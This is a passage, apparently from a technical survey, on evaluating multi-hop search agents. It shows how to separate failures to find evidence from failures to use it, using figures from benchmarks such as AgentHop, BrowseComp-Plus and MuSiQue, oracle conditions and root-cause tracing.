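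AgenticRAGTracer, a set of 1,305 questions, supports this kind of scoring. Park and colleagues describe it as a way to find which hop went wrong. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), it labels each hop and accepts several valid sequences of actions, so an agent isn't penalized for taking a different valid route. Few people outside evaluation research use such methods yet, according to the same survey.

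### Splitting accuracy into two parts

For a group of questions with n hops, accuracy splits as follows:

A(n) = E(n) × C(n) + (1 − E(n)) × L(n).

E is the share of runs in which the agent had complete evidence, meaning the gold evidence for every hop. C is the conversion rate, the share of those runs that ended in a correct answer. L is the share of runs without complete evidence that still ended in a correct answer, through luck, memory or evidence that the scorer didn't count.

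Two agents can have the same accuracy curve for different reasons. In this invented example, neither agent ever answers correctly without complete evidence, so L is zero:

| Hops | Agent A: evidence × conversion = accuracy | Agent B: evidence × conversion = accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% × 88% = 79% | 92% × 87% = 80% |
| 3 | 68% × 88% = 60% | 92% × 65% = 60% |
| 4 | 46% × 88% = 40% | 92% × 44% = 40% |

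As the chain grows, agent A finds less of the evidence, while agent B still finds it but more often fails to use it. If each agent kept answering correctly at the same rate once it had the evidence, finding all of the evidence would raise A's accuracy on four-hop questions from 40% to 88%, but B's only to 44%.

Evaluators can also compare each part with the drop expected from compounding alone. If A found evidence at the same rate at every hop, and found all of it in 90% of two-hop runs, it would find all of it in 85% of three-hop runs and 81% of four-hop runs. It did so in only 68% and 46%, so something besides compounding made the evidence harder to find.

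Conversion rates can mislead when agents find evidence on different questions, because an agent that finds everything only on easy questions will look good at using it. Park and colleagues therefore compared pairs of models on the questions where both had opened all the right papers. On 226 such two-paper questions, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 20 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 3 that Gemini 3 Pro did not. The same test did not separate neighbouring models among the next few in the ranking, even though their conversion rates ranged from 72% to 89%.

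### Two real agents with nearly equal scores

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested six search agents, and all six found a larger share of the gold documents than the share of questions they answered correctly. The gap ranged from 4.6 percentage points for GLM 5.1 to 14.0 for gpt-oss-120b. This gap does not measure how often agents had all the evidence but still answered incorrectly, because the document share also counts partial finds. An agent that found half the documents for every question would score 50% without ever having a complete set.

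Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe the two models' faults as opposite because 48% of Kimi's failures involved no gold document, compared with more than half of DeepSeek's. That difference may be only a few points, and they also call DeepSeek the most balanced of the six models.

Runs that ended without an answer need their own category, because removing them makes the difference between Kimi and DeepSeek clearer. They made up 16.5% of Kimi's runs and 0.7% of DeepSeek's. Among runs that gave a wrong answer, only 24% of Kimi's had found no gold document, while DeepSeek's share must still be about half or more.

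The other failures, in which the agent had found some gold evidence, should also be split by whether it had found all of it. Kimi had found all the gold documents in 71% of these failures, and gpt-oss-120b had in 57%. Many of gpt-oss-120b's apparent failures to use evidence were therefore partly failures to find it.

### Right answers without all the evidence

In AgentHop, where models follow citations from one research paper to one or two others, Park and colleagues report evidence and conversion separately. They count the evidence as complete if the agent read at least one section of every required paper. They do not report L, but it follows from their other figures:

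| Model | Complete evidence | Correct with it | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 96% | 106 of 185 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 73% | 90% | 172 of 274 (63%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 87% | 155 of 267 (58%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 86% | 58 of 171 (34%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 92% | 113 of 292 (39%) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62% | 57% | 63 of 387 (16%) |

About a fifth of the correct answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 codex came from runs without complete evidence. Each question had four options, so guessing explains part of this. Memory probably explains more, since GPT-5.3 codex answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without any tools.

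These answers can hide the effect of an extra hop. GPT-5.3 codex had complete evidence on 81% of the one-paper questions and 62% of the two-paper ones, yet it answered 81% of the first group and 85% of the second correctly. It missed at least one paper on 167 of the two-paper questions but still answered 127 of those correctly. In most of the 167 runs it had read the other paper, which may have been enough to rule out the wrong options. From accuracy alone, it would seem that a second paper made the task no harder.

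Such answers are much rarer when questions are obscure and have no answer options. Liu, Zhu and colleagues looked at 366 questions on which some of their agents found gold evidence and others did not. The agents that found some were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others, so evaluators can almost ignore L on questions like these.

### How agents lose the second paper

A missing paper can be the result of quite different behaviour. Park and colleagues sorted the runs that missed at least one of two required papers by what the agent did after opening the first:

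| Model | Opened neither | Stopped after the first | Searched on without success | Kept reading the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 53% | 27% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21% | 17% | 40% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 25% | 13% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 19% | 4% | 67% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 mostly stopped too early, while DeepSeek-reasoner kept looking in the wrong places. Sonnet's runs usually broke before it had reached either paper. (The 53% for GPT-5.4 is higher than the 34–44% that the paper's main text gives for the two GPT models.)

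An agent can also open the right paper without reading the evidence in it. GPT-5.4 opened both papers on 64% of the two-paper questions, but it opened a section containing the evidence in both papers on only 45%. Across all 19 models, 14% of the runs that counted as complete included none of the passages that directly state the answer. Agents answered correctly in 49% of those runs, compared with 74–78% of the rest. Marking whole documents as gold evidence therefore overstates how well agents find evidence and understates how well they use it.

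### Agents that open nothing

Some agents search and then answer without opening any of the results. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a search tool that returned five short excerpts and another tool for reading the full passages. With reasoning set to the minimum, the model often skipped the reading tool. They then reran the same questions with software that rejected any answer until the model had opened a passage.

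| Question set | Runs with nothing opened, out of 1,000 | Correct | Gain from forced reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1% | 14.9 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 261 | 42.1% | 19.9 points |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5% | 14.9 points |

On HotpotQA, the model could often answer from the excerpts or its memory, so opening nothing is not always a mistake. But the gains from forced reading show that the model got many answers wrong because it skipped a step it could have carried out. Over all 1,000 questions in each set, forced reading raised accuracy by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 points.

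More reasoning does not reliably solve this problem. GPT-5-mini read more at a medium reasoning setting, and in a smaller test at that setting, forcing it to read brought no gain. But when Roh and Han turned on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of runs in which the model opened nothing rose by 6 percentage points on HotpotQA, 25 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 43 on MuSiQue, and accuracy fell on all three.

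Their results also show that fixing one fault can appear to create another. Forced reading raised the odds of an error after opening gold evidence by 46%. The increase came from runs in which the agent had previously opened nothing and so could not have made this kind of error. Among questions where the agent opened something both with and without the rule, the odds did not change. Before concluding that an agent has become worse at using evidence, evaluators should check whether it now opens gold evidence in more of its runs.

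### Fewer facts at later hops

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, measured how the availability of needed evidence changes from hop to hop. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini to split 2,417 MuSiQue questions into smaller ones and search for each, retrieving three passages per search. For each of the 6,404 hops, the same model was given that hop's question and all the passages retrieved so far, but not the answer, and judged whether the passages contained the needed fact.

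| Hop | Fact present | Predicted by compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 22.0% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the first-hop rate raised to the power of the hop number. Its values are close to the observed ones, so a constant risk of failure at each hop could explain most of the fall. The comparison is rough because only the four-hop questions have a fourth hop, and a search can find a later fact even after an earlier hop has failed. But these figures give little reason to think that the fourth fact is much harder to find than the earlier ones once an agent has found the third.

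Mo and colleagues also checked whether the gold passage was missing or was present but lacked the needed fact. They call the second case an extraction failure, although the name suggests that the agent misread the passage. In one example, the question asks for a character's name, which the gold passage never gives.

The paper contains two very different figures for this problem. It reports extraction failures at 27.3% of all hops, but also says that they stay around 9% at every depth. Depth can't explain the difference, since no average of rates near 9% can reach 27%. The explanation is probably that the figures use different definitions:

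| When the gold passage counts as retrieved | Extraction failures | Share of all hops |
|---|---|---|
| If it arrived at this hop or an earlier one | 1,749 | 27.3% |
| Only if it arrived at this hop | 598 | 9.3% |

The choice affects the paper's main claim, that extraction failures make up nearly half of all failures. Under the stricter definition, extraction failures make up about 18% of the hops where the fact was absent.

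The stricter definition also seems more trustworthy. When the gold passage was retrieved at the hop itself, the judge found the fact 82% of the time. The looser definition adds 1,164 hops at which the passage counts as retrieved, but the judge found the fact at only 13 of them. If the right passage had been there, the judge should have found the fact far more often. The looser definition may be counting passages that belong to other hops.

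If the 9% figure is right, extraction failures do not become more common at later hops, and more facts go missing there because the searches fail more often to return the passages that contain them. Searching again with a reworded query raised accuracy by 8.6 points where the gold passage had been missing, but made almost no difference where it had been present.

### Errors passed on from earlier hops

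One early mistake can make every later hop look faulty, as in the Hornsby example. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tries to separate the original mistakes from their consequences. It turns each run into a graph of which steps depend on which, and GPT-4o scores each step from 1 to 5. A low-scoring step counts as a passed-on error if it depends on another low-scoring step, and as a root cause otherwise.

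GPT-4o scores most steps according to the input they received. It would pass a lookup that correctly returned Hornsby's birth date, because the agent asked for that date, and would mark the step that chose Hornsby as the error.

In 450 runs of business tasks such as customer service, 63% of the failed steps counted as passed-on errors. Counting every failed step as a separate fault would therefore give 2.7 times as many faults as root causes. The true share of passed-on errors may be lower, because the rule counts any mistake that follows another as passed on, even if it is new.

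The method chose the same root cause as human annotators 72% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. Without the graph, the same judge matched the annotators only 38% of the time. When the method was wrong, the step it chose was usually only one away from the annotators' choice. However, a third of its errors involved root causes at least three steps back, and another 41% involved several faulty branches that met at one step. Its results therefore most need checking by hand on long and branching questions.

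These tasks averaged only four to six steps, and the agents used older models. On runs from two public benchmarks, the method found the right root cause only 52–61% of the time.

### What can mislead the scorer

The passages marked as gold are rarely the only ones that state a fact. In the study by Mo and colleagues, the gold passage was missing at 3,129 hops, but the judge found the needed fact in other passages at 468 of them (15%). A scorer who checks only for the gold passage would wrongly count those 468 hops as missing evidence. It is better to check whether the agent's context contained the fact, and to add any valid new source to the gold evidence.

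Gold labels can also mark a passage that doesn't state the needed fact. An agent that opens it will count as having complete evidence but may be unable to answer. The scorer would then record a reasoning error when the fault is in the benchmark. A person should check that each hop's question can be answered from its gold passage alone.

An agent may skip a lookup because it remembers the answer, which leaves a gap in its trace even though it made no mistake. Asking the agent each hop's question without tools shows which facts it probably knows. Evaluators can then report those runs separately rather than counting the hop as found or broken. WebDetective instead counts remembered facts as knowledge the agent has, so its gap between knowledge and correct answers is not the same as a low conversion rate.

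Automated checks add errors too. Searching the text for the answer takes little compute but overcounts hits, because a passage can mention a name without stating the relevant fact. On MuSiQue, this method found the answer at 59.8% of hops, while the judging model found the needed fact at 49.1%. The judging model, however, was too strict. It agreed with people on 92% of 200 examples, and in 12 of the 16 disagreements it had rejected evidence that people accepted.

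Comparing the spelling of answers can also misclassify mistakes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that 18–20% of the wrong answers from three of their agents were essentially right but badly formatted, based on how closely the text matched the correct answer. But by the same measure, "1846" is a 75% match for "1864", high enough to count as a formatting problem, so some of those answers were probably wrong.

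Roh and Han first test whether an agent read too little, then whether it answered wrongly after opening gold evidence. Between 11% and 13% of the wrong runs met both definitions and would change category if the order of the tests were reversed. A run could fall into the second category after reading just one gold passage, even if the question needed several.

Even a perfectly scored trace can't prove that the first broken hop caused the wrong answer, because the agent might have failed at a later hop anyway. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) makes this point and therefore tests causes by planting a fault at a known hop and recording what follows. Guo and colleagues instead took 30 failed runs and replaced the suspected root cause with a correct output. The later steps improved in 26 of the runs.

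## Supplying evidence or a plan to find the cause

A trace can show that a passage never reached the agent, but not whether a different query would have found it. An agent that settles on Richard Hornsby never searches for Akroyd Stuart's birth date, so its trace doesn't show what that search would have returned. To find out, researchers have to change something and run the question again.

### Unreachable and unasked evidence

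Wei and colleagues distinguish passages the agent could not reach, which require a better search tool or a larger collection, from passages it never searched for, which require only better queries.

The test changes only how the agent searches and keeps the search tool and the documents the same. Any missing passage that the new run retrieves must have been reachable all along, but a passage that stays missing may or may not have been reachable.

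The change was to have the model (GPT-4o-mini) keep a checklist of the sub-questions it has to answer, which it writes after an initial search. It then searches for one open item at a time and records the passages that support each answer. It is supposed to answer the main question only when no items are open or it has used up its 15 rounds. On the question about the publisher of *The North Star*, the agent without the checklist pursued the wrong man, while the agent with it retrieved the passage about Frederick Douglass's wife. The passage could therefore be retrieved, and the agent without the checklist missed it because it hadn't searched for it.

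Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 MuSiQue questions with and without the checklist, using two embedding models, which match queries to passages by meaning. Wrong answers labelled "missing evidence" fell from 382 to 234 with the first model and from 383 to 274 with the second. Accuracy rose much less, from 44.9% to 50.2% with the first and from 42.3% to 42.8% with the second, because more runs ended in reasoning errors or without an answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main problem shifted from finding evidence to checking whether it was sufficient.

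That conclusion is weaker because errors are labeled differently with and without the checklist. If the agent with the checklist ticks off an item too early, the wrong answer counts as a reasoning error even when a passage is still missing. Without the checklist, the same mistake generally counts as missing evidence. With the second embedding model, the agent with the checklist made 121 reasoning errors. If all of them lacked a passage, the checklist would have raised the number of wrong answers with missing evidence from 383 to 395. The totals therefore don't show how much evidence the checklist recovered, although each recovery still proves that a passage was reachable.

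The checklist also helped least where the chains were longest. The accuracies without it in this table follow from the paper's breakdown of wrong answers by hop count:

| Hops | Questions | First embedding model, without / with | Second embedding model, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 518 | 48% / 57% | 46% / 51% |
| 3 | 316 | 48% / 51% | 44% / 40% |
| 4 | 166 | 28% / 29% | 28% / 22% |

The drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that keeping a list of open sub-questions reduces the fall in accuracy as the chain of lookups gets longer. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might benefit more from the list.

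*DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested reachability another way, by choosing queries for a keyword search tool with knowledge of the right passages. Searching for the HotpotQA question itself found 67% of the gold pages, and adding the best five follow-up queries raised this to 91%, so at most 9% of the pages were unreachable. Of the gold pages that four ordinary agents never retrieved, 53–73% were linked from a page in the top three results of one of their own searches.

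Software can also discard evidence after the search has returned it. In the same study, a common method of choosing ten passages for the final answer favoured passages that several searches had returned. On 14% of HotpotQA questions, it dropped a gold page that a simpler method kept. Repeating a search made this worse, because it raised the ranking of passages the agent already had.

### Changing the search tool

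The opposite experiment keeps the agent and changes the search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 hard search questions with human-checked evidence and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Each model was run with a keyword search tool and with an embedding-based one. Two models were also given all the evidence, so they did not need to search.

| Model | Keyword search | Embedding search | All evidence |
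|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not tested |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | Not tested |
| gpt-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

The better search tool helped every model, but this doesn't prove that the keyword tool couldn't reach the evidence, because a better tool also makes up for badly worded queries. With keyword search, GPT-5 found 62% of the evidence documents and gpt-4.1 found 16%, so at least half of the documents that gpt-4.1 missed were reachable with keyword search.

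Changing only the amount of reasoning gives similar evidence. With embedding search, gpt-oss-20b found 17% of the evidence documents at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest, where it made about 24 searches per question instead of two. At the lowest setting, it had not searched for the additional documents it found at the highest.

The agents couldn't see some of the text because the search tools returned only the beginning of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents marked as containing the answer had it in that part. When Chen, Ma and colleagues added a tool for reading whole documents, gpt-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B gained only about one point, because it opened a document on only about one question in four.

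Later work on the same questions shows that several parts of a search tool can matter. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) links the weakness of keyword search on whole documents to the way it adjusts for document length, so better settings might narrow the gap. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) replaces the search index with command-line tools, which should let the agent reach any passage if it can guess a phrase in it. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) searches long passages but returns only the most relevant snippet of each. It beat two other systems in accuracy and evidence found, with three agent models on three sets of questions. It changes the search method, the length of the results and the handling of repeats at once, so the overall comparison can't show which change mattered.

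### A sequence of oracle conditions

In an oracle condition, the agent receives something it would normally have to find. Running the same questions under several such conditions can narrow down the cause of a failure.

| What the agent receives | Fault this removes | What a gain on long questions only would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The correct source for each hop | Searching the wrong database or collection | The agent loses track of where to look as it moves between sources |
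| The correct plan, without answers | Missing, needless or misordered steps | The agent can plan short questions but not long ones |
| The correct intermediate answers | Wrong or forgotten results from earlier hops | Early mistakes spoil the later hops |
| All the gold evidence | Bad queries, weak search, unopened results and stopping too early | The agent can use the evidence but fails to collect all of it |
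| All the gold evidence, mixed with distractors | The same search faults, but the agent must still pick out the right passages | The agent can pick out the evidence, so collecting it was the problem |

If clean evidence helps on long questions but the mixed set doesn't, the agent probably has trouble telling the right passages from similar ones.

Supplying evidence can raise accuracy more on long questions even if they pose no extra difficulty beyond compounding errors. If every hop succeeds 90% of the time, supplying every answer except the last raises accuracy from 81% to 90% on two-hop questions and from 66% to 90% on four-hop questions. The second gain is larger only because the supplied answers replace three hops instead of one. Within each condition, the drop in accuracy from short to long questions therefore needs to be compared with the drop expected from compounding alone.

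### An example with two and four hops

One four-hop MuSiQue question is about when Napoleon occupied the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died. For this question, the source condition gives the agent the collection to search at each hop. The plan is to identify the woman, then her mother, then the city, then the date. With the intermediate answers, only "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?" remains. The evidence condition supplies the four passages, and the last condition mixes them with passages about, for example, other cities Napoleon occupied.

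Suppose an agent gets these invented scores on many such questions. The predicted four-hop score is the square of the two-hop score, except when the agent is given the intermediate answers. In that case only one hop remains at either length, so the predicted four-hop score equals the two-hop score.

| Supplied | 2 hops | 4 hops, predicted | 4 hops, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 64% | 45% |
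| Source | 81% | 66% | 47% |
| Plan | 82% | 67% | 60% |
| Intermediate answers | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| All evidence | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| Evidence and distractors | 92% | 85% | 74% |

Without help, the agent scores 19 points below the prediction at four hops. Giving it the correct source hardly changes this, but giving it the plan cuts the shortfall to seven points, so poor planning probably causes most of it. The agent uses evidence without distractors about as well as predicted. Distractors lower its score by only two points at two hops but by 11 at four, so it would probably still lose accuracy on long questions even if its searches found all the evidence it needed.

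Giving the agent the intermediate answers still leaves a ten-point difference between the two question lengths. Mistakes at earlier hops can't explain it, because the agent no longer makes those hops. The last hops of the four-hop questions may be harder, which the evaluator could check by asking them separately.

These gains overlap. At four hops, the source, plan, intermediate answers and evidence add 2, 15, 33 and 40 points, which makes 90, although the agent had only 55 to gain. Intermediate answers reveal much of the plan, and the evidence usually contains the intermediate answers. Testing the plan and the evidence together as well as separately would show how much their gains overlap.

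Besides changing the search, supplying evidence shortens the context, because the agent no longer has to read pages of useless results. The passages also show which people and places matter, and their order can reveal the plan. The agent no longer has to decide when to stop searching.

Evaluators can control for some of this. They can shuffle the passages and add unrelated text until the context is as long as it is in an ordinary run. They can insert a missing gold passage into the results of the agent's own searches, so that the agent still has to plan, read and decide when it has enough evidence.

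### Oracle conditions in a retail test

In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran four of these conditions on questions about a simulated retailer. The data include order tables, customer reviews and sales scripts. Level 1 questions need one source and roughly one lookup, and each higher level adds another linked question. For example, one asks for the original price of the product that has the highest conversion rate for a certain seller.

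The table gives accuracy on questions that need only tables, only text, or both.

| Supplied | Level 2: tables / text / both | Level 3: tables / text / both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% / 40% / 46% | 38% / 22% / 26% |
| Correct source | 53% / 44% / 49% | 39% / 27% / 27% |
| Correct plan | 69% / 33% / 61% | 59% / 25% / 44% |
| Intermediate answers | 47% / 44% / 62% | 50% / 43% / 47% |
| All evidence | 98% / 99% / 99% | 98% / 97% / 99% |

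When the agent was given all the evidence, its accuracy was between 97% and 99% at every level. Choi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in retrieving evidence, not in interpreting it. But the evidence for a table question may leave little to interpret. People who checked the benchmark saw the output of the correct database query as the evidence for these questions. If the agent was given the same output, it already had the total when asked about total revenue.

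The plan and the intermediate answers helped more at level 3 than at level 2. Averaged over the three kinds of question, the plan added about 7 points at level 2 and 14 at level 3, and the intermediate answers added about 4 and 18. The correct source added no more than 3 points at either level.

Comparing these scores with level 1 suggests different causes for text and tables. The system answered 62.5% of the level 1 text questions correctly. If each further lookup were as likely to succeed as the first, accuracy would be 39% at level 2 and 24% at level 3, close to the actual 40% and 22%. Text searches were already unreliable at level 1, and longer chains contained more of them.

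If each lookup in a table question succeeded independently at the level 1 rate of 85.7%, scores would be about 73% at level 2 and 63% at level 3. The actual scores were 56% and 38%. Supplying the plan raised the level 3 score to 59%, so most of the extra loss at that level seems to come from planning. The comparison is rough because the later lookups may involve harder kinds of calculation.

Supplying the plan lowered the score by seven points on level 2 text questions, and supplying the intermediate answers lowered it by nine on level 2 table questions. One possible reason is that a single database query can sometimes do two steps at once, so supplying the first result breaks up a calculation the system could already do. When help lowers accuracy, the change in score can't measure how much harm the corresponding fault causes.

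### Testing the use of evidence without search

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the search step. Doctoral students wrote problems based on recent theoretical papers and listed the concepts, such as theorems or formulas, that each one required. The models answered in a single pass under four conditions.

| Supplied with the question | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
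|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 65.8% | 64.2% |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% | 71.1% | 53.7% |
| Relevant documents | 62.9% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| The concepts, without documents | 75.4% | 83.8% | 80.9% |

Distractors lowered the average by about 12 points, but they barely affected GPT-5.2. Most models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. Ying and colleagues suggest that documents can make a model abandon a workable line of reasoning without building a new one from the evidence.

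The 12.5-point gap between the documents and the concepts is meant to measure how hard it is to extract the right ideas from a paper, but it may partly reflect missing evidence. The software cut the middle out of texts longer than 30,000 characters, as many research papers are, so some of the needed ideas may never have reached the models.

The models still got a quarter of the problems wrong when they had every concept, and they did worse on problems that needed more of them. This is good evidence that using supplied information can be difficult in itself. But the share they got wrong depends partly on how the researchers chose the problems. They kept a problem only if a test model failed it in all three attempts without the concepts and had mixed results with them, or in some cases with the documents. This excluded many problems that the concepts would have made easy.

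### Why researchers blame different causes

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tested models without an agent's search loop, and found that newer models, too, missed a substantial share of questions even when they had the evidence. The questions were about charts, tables and page layouts in long documents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.9% with three pages chosen by a search tool and 81.7% with the right pages. Adding typed-out copies of the tables raised accuracy on table questions by another 13–14 points, so the models had trouble reading what was on the page. Most of the questions need only one page, so these results are not evidence about long chains.

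| Test | Task | Model | With search or distractors | With the right evidence | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ma and colleagues | Obscure facts from the web | gpt-4.1 | 35% | 93% | 7% |
| Choi and colleagues, level 3 | Linked retail questions | gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 98% | 2% |
| Ying and colleagues | Problems from theoretical papers | Average of 14 | 51% | 63% | 37% |
| Sourati and colleagues | Charts, tables and layouts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 82% | 18% |

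Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much work remains once the model has the evidence. In the web and retail tests, the evidence often states the answer or comes close to it. The theoretical problems still require a derivation, and the document questions require reading values from an image. Tests that leave little work will usually suggest that failures come from search, while tests that leave more will usually suggest that they come from how the model uses the evidence.

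The results also depend on which model is tested. gpt-4.1 gained 58 points from receiving the evidence for the web questions, but GPT-5 could gain at most 30, because it already scored 70% with embedding search. Testing an older or weaker searcher can therefore overstate how much search limits current agents. Models can also fail in different ways on the same test. Park and colleagues report that on the two-paper questions in AgentHop, Gemma-4-31B answered 86% correctly when it had opened both papers, but it opened both on only 52%. MiniMax M2.7 often failed even with both papers open. In *AGORA* (2026), a test on workplace documents, GPT-5.5's most common failure was running out of time, turns or context, which the DeepSeek-V4 models almost never did.

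Researchers also use different names for the same failure. In BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 83% when it was given the evidence. Someone counting missing passages would call this a search problem, but Chen, Ma and colleagues attribute it to the model's difficulty in combining reasoning with search. By the definitions used here, it is mostly a reasoning failure, because the model rarely searched.

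An agent's failure to stop and answer can also look like a search problem. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of turns on about a quarter of its questions. In 92% of those runs, the right answer was already in its history. Prompting the agent to commit to an answer after 14 of the 20 turns raised accuracy from 49.1% to 53.1%. Supplying all the evidence would probably have raised accuracy too, so a researcher who tried only that could have concluded that the agent was bad at searching.

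One way to avoid these problems is to give several models the same real search history instead of gold evidence. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) does this for a scientific diagnosis task in which agents usually came across the decisive evidence but often failed to act on it. Seven models read the same 43 recorded investigations, each cut off just before the original agent gave its diagnosis. Because the models all read the same records, differences between their answers can't come from differences in search. The records also keep the clutter and false leads that gold evidence leaves out.
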